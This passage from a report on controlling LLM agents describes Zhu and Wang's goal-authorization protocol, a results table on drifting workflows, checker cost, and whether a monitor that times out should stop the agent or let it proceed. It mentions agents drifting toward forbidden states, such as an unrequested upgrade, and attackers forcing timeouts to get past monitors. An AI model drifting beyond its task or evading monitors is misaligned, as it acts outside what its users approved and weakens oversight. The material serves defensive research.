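Zhu and Wang require authorization for each change of goal. At the start, the user or a trusted service approves a structured contract for the task. It contains the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, its obligations, and a condition for success. When the agent creates, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must describe the subgoal in the same terms. The central condition is

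K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ K_contract

K_new contains every sequence of actions that the subgoal could still lead to. K_parent and K_contract contain the sequences that the parent goal and the contract still permit, given what the agent has already done. The subgoal also must not use more resources, drop an obligation or replace the success condition with an easier one.

The checker returns one of four results. "Allow" activates the subgoal, and "deny" rejects it. "Reauthorize" means the policy or the data have changed since the check, and "indeterminate" means the checker can't decide. If the contract for "cancel RES123" included no upgrade, the checker would deny the business-class workaround before the agent could make the first call.

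Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 48 pairs of workflows, each with a harmless version and one in which the agent drifts from the task. The full protocol completed all 48 harmless versions. The table shows the results for the drifting versions under four kinds of control.

| Control | Drifted workflows completed | Forbidden state reached |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
| Check of each step's stated purpose | 39 | 33 |
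| Check of the whole sequence of actions | 11 | 0 |
| Full protocol | 0 | 0 |

The check of whole sequences already prevents every forbidden state, but it let through five workflows with an overly broad scope, five with outdated permissions, and one that combined subgoals without the required evidence. By design, the check receives no information about scope, evidence, or whether permissions are current, so it could not have caught these workflows.

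The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, basing half of them on tasks from public benchmarks, and the 48 pairs have only 25 distinct structures. The test is good evidence that the software implements the protocol, but because it used no language model, it can't show how often real agents drift or whether they would describe their subgoals correctly.

The median check took 84 microseconds on a laptop-class chip, so speed isn't a problem for small tasks. Combining subgoals is more difficult, because the checker goes through every order in which their steps could interleave. Two subgoals with ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ steps and no fixed order between them have

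(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)! / (ℓ₁! · ℓ₂!)

possible orders. For two subgoals of five distinct steps each, that is 252, just within the software's limit of 256. With six steps each, it is 924, and the checker returns "indeterminate".

The protocol also requires a structured contract that somebody has approved, and it doesn't cover translating a customer's request into one. If the customer adds another request mid-conversation, the airline needs a new contract. The protocol therefore suits a software deployment with a fixed purpose better than a customer-service chat.

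### When the checker or the agent runs out of attempts

A solver may fail to reach an answer in time, and a model may use up its attempts without proposing an acceptable call. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.3, that is 17% after five attempts and 3% after ten. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that gets the situation wrong tends to repeat its mistake. Extra attempts therefore often help less than the formula predicts, and they still use time and tokens.

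The designer has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop or proceed. Zhu and Wang's monitor and Agent-C stop the agent, while Reddy and colleagues' gates and Meta-Ctrl's fallback let it proceed. Sistla and colleagues counted a timeout as letting the run proceed. This didn't affect Tether's detection rate, because the only harmful run that timed out had already been blocked. In a live system, though, an attacker could try to cause timeouts. If the monitor stops the agent instead, an attacker could keep the agent from working, a risk Zhu and Wang acknowledge.

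Stopping is not always the safe choice, as the isolation example shows. If the solver times out while the agent is trying to restore H7 with a valid approval, Agent-C blocks the restoration and the host stays offline. The default should therefore depend on the call:

| Call without a verdict | Risk of proceeding | Risk of stopping | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the public baggage rules | Almost none | The customer waits | Proceed and log the failure |
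| Cancel RES123 | The agent cancels a flown trip | The customer waits | Stop and hand the case to a human |
| Restore H7 after approval | An infected host may rejoin the network | A working host stays offline | Alert the duty manager, who decides |

The last two defaults require someone to be available. An airline that runs its agent overnight without staff would have to tell the customer that the cancellation is pending, and record when the request arrived so that the customer doesn't miss the 24-hour cancellation window because of the delay.
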